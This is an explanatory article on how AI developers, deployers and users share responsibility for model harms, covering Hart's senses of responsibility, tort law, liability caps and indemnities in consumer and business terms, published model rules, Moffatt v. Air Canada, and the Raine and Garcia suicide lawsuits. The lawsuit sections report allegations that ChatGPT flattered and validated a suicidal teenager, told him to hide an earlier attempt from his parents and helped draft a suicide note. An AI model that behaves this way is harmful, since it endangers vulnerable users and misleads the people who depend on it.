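# How AI developers define and assign responsibility for model harms

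## What "responsibility" means and who is in the chain

AI developers are the organisations that train AI models and make them available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest. Their general-purpose models write text and code, generate images and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. These models sometimes contribute to harm: a chatbot may encourage a user to do something dangerous, an image generator may turn a stranger's photograph into a fake nude, or an automated agent may break into another company's systems. The blame can fall on the developer, on the business that built a product around the model, on the person who typed the request, or on nobody.

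Developers use their terms of service, published rules for model behaviour, court filings and public pledges to take positions on who is responsible for model harms. Legislators and judges also take positions, and theirs are binding. Some of the disagreement is about facts or money, but much of it arises because "responsible" has several meanings that people rarely separate.

### Hart's sea captain

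The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, a duty that came with the job and that Hart called role-responsibility. He got drunk every night and was causally responsible for the loss of the ship, because his drinking brought it about. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions despite rumours of insanity. This is capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand and control one's actions. A criminal court held him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost, and Hart added that he was morally responsible for the deaths. These are all forms of liability-responsibility,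 which means being open to punishment, damages or blame.

The captain always blamed the winter storms for sinking his ship. His defence works only in the causal sense of "responsibility", since a storm can sink a ship as well as a captain can, and it doesn't change his duty to the passengers.

Hart used "role" loosely enough to include informal agreements. Two friends on a mountaineering trip may agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, and each then has a role-responsibility. A role can therefore come from an agreement as well as from an office, and AI companies often assign roles in their contracts with customers. The legal scholar Peter Cane has argued that the role-responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power rather than physical and mental capacity. If the same holds for companies, assessing a developer's responsibility requires establishing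 what it had the power to decide.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues apply Hart's scheme to AI. They leave out capacity because they assume the people involved have it. In their account, an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. By this reasoning, a company cannot transfer responsibility to its model. They count an actor as a cause of a harm if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. This test is broad enough that a developer, a business customer and a user can all pass it for the same death.

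Contributing to a harm does not by itself make someone liable. Negligence also requires a legal duty, and moral blame requires that the actor could have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, points out that a person can also be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The usual case is an employer who is liable for an employee's wrongdoing.

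"Accountability" has a narrower and more useful meaning than "responsibility", though the two are often used as synonyms. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits companies well. It excludes much of what is called accountability. For example, a developer that posts a safety report on its own website is being transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific body can question the report and act on the answers.

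A company can accept responsibility in one of these senses and deny it in another. Suppose a company called Larch trains a language model, and Harbour, a pharmacy chain, puts it into an app that answers questions about medicines. A customer asks how much of a sedative to give her elderly father. The app names a dose several times too high, and he spends a month in hospital. Larch's chief executive announces that the company "takes responsibility for the safety of its models" and publishes an account of the error. Two months later, Larch's lawyers deny that it is responsible for the father's injuries, arguing that Harbour had agreed to check medical answers and that the customer ignored a notice telling her to ask a pharmacist. The two statements are consistent because the chief executive accepted a role without accepting liability, and so did not promise to pay the hospital bill.

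### Developer, deployer, user, third party

Larch is the developer. Harbour is the deployer, the business or public body that uses a model in a product or service. The daughter is the user, and the father is a third party, someone who is harmed but has no contract with any of the others. EU law calls the developer a "provider", and some companies' documents call the deployer an "operator".

The developer knows most about the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. The developer also decides what safeguards to build in and whether to release the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can usually monitor use and cut off a customer.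 But Larch does not know who is asking, and it cannot tell from its training runs that Harbour's customers will ask about frail parents.

A deployer chooses the model's purpose, audience and warnings, decides whether a person checks the answers, and receives complaints first. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own data, which makes it partly a developer. But it can't see how the model came to behave as it does. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability, some respondents wanted the burden on developers because of their privileged knowledge. Others, including the Center for Data Innovation, wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers because their decisions do most to determine the effect on society. NTIA concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024)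 that both should be accountable, and that developers should tell deployers what a system is for while deployers should report back what it does in practice.

The user controls the prompt and decides what to do with the answer. She may also be the only one who knows why she is asking. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of discussions in Singapore among people from industry, government and academia, Norhashim notes that users feel remote from the controls of an AI system. As a result, they rely on it too much and feel less responsible for the outcome. The third party usually can't see or control any part of the exchange, and the father may not even have known that his daughter consulted an app.

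The chain is often shorter. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, so it is developer and deployer and cannot blame a separate deployer. By contrast, developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Once they release a model, they can no longer see how it is used and lose most of their control over it.

Participants in the Singapore discussions compared the developer to a supplier of raw materials, a maker of components and a university. A raw-material supplier is responsible for the general soundness of the material and little else, whereas an injured consumer might trace a fault up the production line to a component maker. Norhashim reports that the choice between the first two depended on how much the developer's design decisions shape the final product and whether the developer alone knows the flaws. By both criteria, a modern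 chatbot model looks like a component, because its developer has deliberately trained its manner, its refusals and its willingness to give medical advice, and has kept most of the details private. The comparison with a university, which is not responsible for what its graduates do, is weaker because graduates are legal persons whom a court can hold liable themselves.

The people with the most knowledge and control do not always take the blame, because the person nearest to an accident is often the easiest to sue or prosecute. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. As Porter and colleagues recount, investigators had also documented serious engineering failures, but prosecutors never charged the Uber division that ran the tests, and the driver alone carried criminal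 liability.

### The legal routes to a remedy

The father's lawyers would probably begin with tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. The definitions that follow apply in common-law countries such as the United States and England, though details vary by country.

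*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to act as a reasonable person (or professional) would have, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was actual damage. Causation normally means that the injury would not have happened without the breach.

According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so developers of the most advanced models already face considerable legal exposure. Because the duty does not come from a contract, Larch's agreement with Harbour does not rule out the father's claim. His physical injury also helps his claim, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss.

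*Product liability* makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for injuries it causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) explains that this covers injuries to third parties as well as buyers. Liability is generally strict, meaning the claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. Lawyers distinguish a manufacturing defect (one item departs from its intended design), a design defect (the whole line is unreasonably dangerous) and a failure to warn.

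Manufacturing defects hardly arise with a model because every copy is the same, so the argument is mostly about design and warnings. On those questions, many American courts ask whether a safer design or a better warning was reasonably available, which is close to a negligence test. Lawyers also disagree about whether a chatbot is a "product" at all.

*Contract* law enforces the promises that parties make to each other, and outsiders can rarely rely on them. An *indemnity* is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses. If Harbour has indemnified Larch, the father can still sue Larch, and Harbour then reimburses Larch if it has the money. Norhashim notes that some developers also indemnify customers who face copyright claims over a model. Developers may supply a model "as is", without guarantees, but statutes limit how much risk a contract can shift. Under the Unfair Contract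 Terms Act, a British law that also applies in Singapore, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

*Consumer protection law* forbids businesses from treating customers unfairly or misleading them. Public agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission enforce it, and under some statutes consumers can also sue. A business can break it by making a false claim about a model's safety, even if the model has no defect.

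*Public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Blocking a road and polluting a river are classic examples. Governments bring most of these cases, and they usually ask the court to make the defendant stop or pay to fix the problem. A private person can normally sue only if they suffered a special harm that the rest of the public did not.

*Regulatory duties* are obligations a company owes the state under a statute, such as testing a system before release or reporting serious incidents. A company can breach one without hurting anybody, and complying with all of them does not rule out injuring someone.

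The last category matters to victims because a large fine can look like justice without compensating them. Suppose a regulator fines Larch for skipping a test that the law requires. The regulator bases the fine on the seriousness of the breach or the size of the company, not on the father's hospital bill, and the money normally goes to the government. Some agencies can order a company to repay the people it harmed. Without such an order, the father has to bring a civil claim to recover the money, and he must prove his injury and what caused it. The fine may help his claim, since many American courts accept the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

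### How well existing law fits

Bengio and colleagues found it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from general-purpose AI. AI companies are subject to tort, criminal and contract law, and victims can seek compensation, but these laws are difficult to apply. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. AI agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and say it remains unclear what effect these difficulties will have in practice.

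This is compatible with the view on Lawfare that developers are already exposed to liability. The duty of care is the easier part of the father's case. Breach and causation are harder to prove because the evidence for both sits on Larch's servers. American courts can order a defendant to hand over internal documents, but those may not explain why the model named that dose. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, so Larch's own engineers may not know either. A missing explanation is a problem of proof, and courts have dealt with those before. It does not establish the "responsibility gap" that some writers say AI creates, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

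In product liability, the malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed when direct evidence is missing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) urges courts to adopt a similar doctrine in negligence and to widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior resembles seriously wrongful human conduct. Even so, Ramakrishnan considers tort law inadequate for governing the most advanced models and in some respects "actively perverse", because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it.

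## What the companies' contracts and model rules say

AI developers set out their positions on responsibility in customer contracts and in rules for their models. Consumers and business customers accept the contract when they sign up, and it divides legal risk between them and the developer in a form that a court can enforce. The model rules, which customers do not sign, guide training and describe how a model should behave when a request could lead to harm.

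### Consumer terms

Although the contracts use stock legal phrasing, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation among the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, apply to ChatGPT users outside Europe. OpenAI supplies the service "as is". The user owns the output and is responsible for "Content", which covers both what the user types and what ChatGPT answers. Users must check answers before relying on them or sharing them. They may not use an answer about a person to make important decisions about that person's credit, job, housing or medical care.

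Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, cover the chatbot Claude. Users are responsible for their inputs and for "Actions", the steps Claude takes on a computer on their behalf. Anthropic does not explicitly make users responsible for outputs, but it warns them not to rely on any output without confirming it independently, and all use is at their own risk.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, now belongs to SpaceX and contracts under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, updated on 27 October 2026, are blunter: "We are not responsible for User Content or Agentic Actions." User Content includes Grok's answers. SpaceXSI also disclaims liability for personal injury resulting from use of the service. X's own terms apply to people who use Grok inside the social network, and since 15 January 2026 those terms have also counted prompts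 and outputs as the user's content, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

Contract clauses about a model's actions matter more as models do more without supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features responsible for what the agents do and buy on their behalf, and require users to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". In Hart's vocabulary, OpenAI gives users a role-responsibility. Users have some of the power that the role requires, since they can set limits and withhold a payment card. But people delegate tasks partly so that they don't have to watch them, and users can't inspect how OpenAI trained the agent.

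Some disclaimers fit poorly with the products they cover. OpenAI states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A few paragraphs earlier, it requires users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify the product's information and apply their own professional judgement to each patient. The two clauses are consistent if the clinician does all the diagnosing. When OpenAI revised its consumer wording on professional advice, it said it had not changed how the model behaved. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* read the wording as an attempt to shift responsibility to the user. One of them, Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel, doubted that anyone could yet know whether it would work as a defence. OpenAI has since cited its terms in a lawsuit over a user's death.

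Microsoft's consumer terms for its Copilot assistant, dated 24 October 2025, included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", as Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reported. According to TechRound, a Microsoft spokesperson called this "legacy language" from Copilot's origins in the Bing search engine and promised to change it. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* pointed out that the clause never applied to organisations. Even for consumers, the clause would probably have given Microsoft little protection. Consumer protection agencies look at the overall impression a company gives its customers, and fine print does not usually rescue advertising that contradicts it.

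### What a capped claim is worth

OpenAI limits its total liability to a consumer to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose, whichever is greater. If a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for the past year loses $50,000 because ChatGPT gave her the wrong tax deadline, she could claim at most $240 under the contract. Someone using the free version could claim at most $100.

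Other developers use the same kind of formula with different numbers. The May 2024 version of Google's general Terms of Service has a higher floor of $200.

| Consumer terms | Cap on the developer's liability | Most the $20 subscriber could claim after one year | Must individual users indemnify the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | No, only businesses and organisations |
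| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | Yes |
| SpaceXSI | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $240 | Yes |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $240 | No, only businesses and organisations |

The subscriber may not even get the $240. OpenAI excludes some categories of damages, including lost profits and other indirect losses, and the cap applies to what remains. If her $50,000 was the expected profit on a deal that fell through, she can claim nothing under the contract. Anthropic excludes direct damages as well, so its cap applies only where the law does not permit that exclusion.

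The contracts' procedural rules reduce the value of a claim further. OpenAI's consumers must take most disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They also give up the right to join a class action. Few lawyers will take a single $240 claim, and class actions exist largely to make such claims worth bringing. Consumers can still use small claims court. SpaceXSI requires American consumers to sue in courts in two Texas counties, bars class actions and allows one year to bring a claim under federal law.

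All these limits apply only as far as the law permits, and the law permits much less when somebody is physically hurt. California law governs OpenAI's consumer contract. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents parties from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the rule also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the same court refused to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence in a case about a child who drowned at a summer camp.

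It is harder to predict whether California courts would enforce a waiver of liability for ordinary carelessness, because they do enforce some, such as those for gyms and risky sports. Much depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product, because American courts generally do not let the seller of a defective product use a disclaimer to defeat a claim for bodily injury. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars businesses from using consumer contracts to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. SpaceXSI gives Grok users in Europe better terms than those in the United States. In its separate terms for European consumers, it accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses and undertakes not to limit its liability where that would be unlawful.

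The subscriber with the tax problem is in the position where a cap is most likely to hold, because her loss is purely financial.

A cap also has no effect on people who never accepted it. The elderly father in the pharmacy example had no account with Larch or Harbour, and his daughter could not sign away his right to sue by clicking "agree". But the contract's indemnity can still shift the cost to the user. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper tells Claude to tidy a client's files, Claude deletes them, and the client wins $50,000 from Anthropic. Under the wording of Anthropic's consumer terms, the bookkeeper must cover claims arising from her use of the service, and no cap limits what she owes. The cap would, however, limit her own claim against Anthropic to $120 if the lost files had been hers.

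A court might well refuse to make an individual user pay for a fault in the model, since California judges require clear language before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence. OpenAI avoids this problem by asking only businesses and organisations for an indemnity. Microsoft asks individual Copilot users for one, as Office Watch's *Six More Warnings Hidden in Copilot’s Legal Fine Print* noted.

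### When the business customer pays

A deployer signs a different contract. OpenAI's business agreement, published in May 2025, makes the customer solely responsible for all use of outputs and for judging whether they are accurate enough for its purpose. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to "Customer Applications", the products the customer builds on the model.

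If Larch had used this contract, the indemnity would cover the father's lawsuit because Harbour's app is a customer application, even if Harbour had broken no rule. The clause has no exception for cases where the model was at fault and the app was not. Harbour's lawyers could argue that a court should read the clause more narrowly, but the text favours Larch.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer makes a narrower promise, to cover claims related to inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies. A pharmacy that followed every rule would have a better argument here than under OpenAI's wording. It might still have to cover the father's claim, because that claim is plainly related to the daughter's question, which was an input. The customer does not have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement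 or violation of law. That list does not name negligence, so the parties would argue about whether negligence counts as a violation of law.

The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) goes furthest in making the customer responsible. The customer is "fully responsible and liable for all acts and omissions of its End Users" and indemnifies SpaceXSI for claims related to any product that combines the customer's software with Grok. The indemnity also covers products that the customer's own customers build on top of that product.

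All three companies cap each side's ordinary liability at 12 months of fees but exclude indemnities from the cap. A small deployer can therefore owe far more than it can recover. If Harbour pays $30,000 a year for access to a model and a fault in it ruins Harbour's business, Harbour can recover at most $30,000. But if the father wins $2 million from Larch and the indemnity applies, Harbour owes the full $2 million.

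Developers can defend this arrangement. A developer with thousands of business customers cannot review each of their products, and if it carried the risk for all of them, it would have to charge careful customers for harm caused by careless ones. That is a good reason for Harbour to pay when it failed to check medical answers, but not when the harm came from a flaw that only Larch could have found. Large customers can often negotiate different terms in private, so the published terms mostly bind smaller firms.

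Meta's contract for its open-weight models, the Llama 4 Community License of April 2025, is simpler. Anyone who uses the models assumes the risks and indemnifies Meta against claims by third parties. These users pay no subscription fees on which Meta could base a liability cap.

### When the developer pays

Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI promises to defend business customers, and to pay what they owe, if a third party claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic makes a similar promise to paying customers and extends it to claims about the data it used in training. Microsoft and Google announced comparable commitments for their business customers in September and October 2023. OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability caps don't apply to these promises, so either company could in principle have to pay a multimillion-dollar judgment against a customer with a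 $30,000 contract.

The exclusions determine how much this is worth. OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- disabled or ignored filters, citations or safety features;
- modified the output or combined it with other companies' products;
- had no right to use the input or the data for fine-tuning;
- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade;
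- received the disputed material from a third party's service.

OpenAI's exclusion for modified output could apply to much ordinary work. A magazine that generates an illustration and crops it before printing has modified it, and OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply where" output has been modified. Anthropic also excludes modifications, but only "to the extent" that the claim arises from them. If the infringing part of the picture was there before the magazine cropped it, Anthropic's indemnity still covers the magazine, but OpenAI's may not. OpenAI also gives no indemnity for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices.

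SpaceXSI makes a weaker promise, which covers claims that authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property but not claims arising from products that customers build with Grok. Customers must also indemnify SpaceXSI if their use or distribution of outputs infringes someone's rights. If a customer is sued over a Grok image, each side could have a clause requiring the other to pay.

None of these companies gives business customers a comparable indemnity for bodily injury. The likely reason is commercial. Copyright owners were already suing developers when the indemnities appeared, and fear of being sued next gave corporate buyers a reason not to buy. Developers also control the training data, so they are the natural party to bear the copyright risk. The same reasoning would apply to dangerous tendencies produced by training, such as overconfidence about drug doses, but buyers have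 not been as successful in pressing for that protection.

### Rules written for the models

In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, a statement of the character and conduct it wants from the model. Operators, the constitution's term for deployers, must accept Anthropic's usage policies and thereby take on responsibility for ensuring that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms. In return, Claude should follow an operator's unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, but it should give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Operators cannot switch off every protection. For example, Claude should always be willing to point someone to emergency services if their life is at risk.

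Anthropic also says Claude should hold itself to a higher standard for things it does unprompted than for things someone told it to do, and for harm it causes directly than for harm that comes about through another person's free choice. Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to a student who later broke in, though both may have done wrong.

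Claude usually cannot check what people tell it about themselves. Anthropic says that even unverified context can make a request more or less plausible, and that someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. A user who seems to be a doctor may get a fuller answer about maximum doses, although Claude should remember that people pretend to be doctors. If the daughter in the pharmacy example had falsely said she was a nurse, Claude would have behaved reasonably by acting on a sensible reading of what it knew. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one requester in a million means harm, because believing that person's story could lead to many deaths.

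In the same document, Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude. It concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but it takes full responsibility for its own actions regardless. It also counts inaction in training as a choice it is responsible for, so it could not excuse a bad trait by saying that nobody put it there deliberately. These statements are unusually direct for a company, but they include no promise of compensation, and Anthropic's consumer contract excludes liability for negligence as far as the law allows.

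OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since. It puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of deployers (which it calls "developers"), then those of users. The first version addressed users who lie to get around a refusal, using the example of someone who asks about shoplifting methods and says they want to prevent theft. OpenAI wrote that it considered many such cases "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which it would handle by acting against the user's account.

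That sentence sorts failures for engineering purposes. If the model misbehaved, OpenAI should retrain it, and if the user did, OpenAI should suspend the user. That division of work is sensible, but a shopkeeper who lost stock might think both the model and the user had misbehaved.

The contract and the model's instructions also support each other. In the Model Spec of February 2025, OpenAI told the model to assume that users have the rights to any text they ask it to transform, because the terms of use forbid users to violate other people's rights. A refusal may protect the developer as well as the public. The same version of the Model Spec listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among three general goals for model behaviour, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to consider the legal and financial harm its conduct could cause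 the company, but to give the company's interests no other special weight when it advises people.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft mainly covers who has the authority to direct and stop a model. This bears on responsibility indirectly, because it is easier to blame someone for harm if they could have stopped the system and did not.

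### Weighing a harm and paying for it

These rules all help a model decide what to do before anything has gone wrong, whereas a court decides afterwards who pays. Suppose the daughter did lie about being a nurse. Claude would count the lie as a reason to regard its answer as reasonable, but the father's lawyers would treat it as one fact among several. They would also ask whether a careful company should have expected relatives to pose as nurses, and whether the app should have asked the patient's age before naming a dose. If the judge or jury found several parties at fault, many American states would divide the damages between them by percentage, and some would let the father collect the whole sum from any one of them. The daughter's lie might increase her share, but it would not cancel the father's claim, because he did not lie.

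Published rules can still matter in a lawsuit, sometimes to the developer's disadvantage. American courts often admit a company's internal standards as evidence of what reasonable care required, although a breach of them does not prove negligence. If a developer has written that its model should refer people in danger to emergency services and the model did not, a claimant can argue that the company knew of the risk and of a safer response. Vaguer rules give claimants less evidence, so developers have an unwelcome incentive to write them. Ramakrishnan identified a similar incentive for companies to avoid investigating dangers and recording their findings.

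A small case involving Air Canada has already raised the question of whether a company is liable for its model's conduct. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he went to the airline's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused his request.

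Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. He therefore held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence in which someone suffers a loss by relying on a careless false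 statement.

Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. The tribunal awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal heard nothing about how the chatbot worked, and no developer was a party to the case.

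A deployer that lost such a case today would find it hard to recover the money from its model's developer unless it had negotiated better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both make business customers responsible for checking whether outputs suit their purpose, and their indemnities cover intellectual property claims rather than wrong answers about fares.

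## Adam Raine and the lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so there is no separate deployer to share the blame. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old high school student in California. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Dozens of other users and families have since filed similar suits.

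As of early December 2026, there were no reports that a court had decided whether OpenAI was liable for Adam's death, and no trial had tested either side's account of his conversations with ChatGPT.

### What the parents allege

The Raines' central claim is that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed" (quoted in Courthouse News), because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever Adam expressed. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) gives figures from the case: Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but the parents say it also advised Adam not to tell them about an earlier attempt and helped him write a suicide note, and that OpenAI never ended the conversation.

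They trace this to the model Adam used, GPT-4o, which imitated human warmth and tended towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They allege that Altman brought forward its release in 2024 to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (suit quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI already used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If they can prove that, they will have good evidence that a safer design was available.

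In their original *Complaint*, the Raines claimed strict product liability and negligence, alleging defective design and failure to warn under each. They also sued for wrongful death and unfair business practices. The defendants were OpenAI, Altman, ten unnamed employees, and ten unnamed investors. The Raines want money and court orders that would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts, and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls voluntarily in September 2025.

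The Raines amended their claim on 22 October 2025 to allege that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on suicide in the Model Spec and the guidelines that preceded it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), they say the second change, two months before Adam died, removed suicide and self-harm from a list in the Model Spec. Their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) says OpenAI made both changes to increase user engagement. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time* that the amendment changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

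The family's lawyers also say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April. The timing fits their account, but Adam might also have written more because his condition was getting worse for other reasons. OpenAI could defend the rule change by arguing that a person in crisis may be worse off if a chatbot refuses to talk. The parents have to show that the company had a worse reason for the change, and its internal messages are the most likely place to find evidence of one.

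### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it, and that people around him had ignored him when he repeatedly reached out to them.

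OpenAI also argued that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, a passage that Futurism reproduced. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, the company cited terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid questions about self-harm. It also accused Adam of disguising his intentions to get around the safety features.

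OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, said the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, even in Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

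These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still encourage a suicidal boy in between. Before OpenAI answered the lawsuit, *For All Issues So Triable*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that the full logs would contain many attempts to steer Adam towards help, since his parents' lawyers had quoted none. The referrals help OpenAI argue that it warned Adam, but they are less useful for defending ChatGPT's design, because his parents object partly that a system able to recognise a crisis so many times kept chatting.

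OpenAI's terms of use are weak as a contract in this case because California lets people under 18 cancel most contracts they have made, and lets a minor's heirs do so if the minor dies. Cancelling would also put OpenAI's liability cap in doubt. The terms therefore matter mainly as evidence that Adam used the product in a way OpenAI had forbidden.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

An American court had already considered some of these questions in a case about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in Florida in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of helping to build the business.

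In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company had argued that its chatbot was a service, but Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims because those claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She also kept the founders and Google in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, said the judge found the allegations sufficient to suggest that Google gave significant help and knew of the dangers.

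At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. Conway therefore made no finding about why Sewell died. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms, so no jury heard the evidence.

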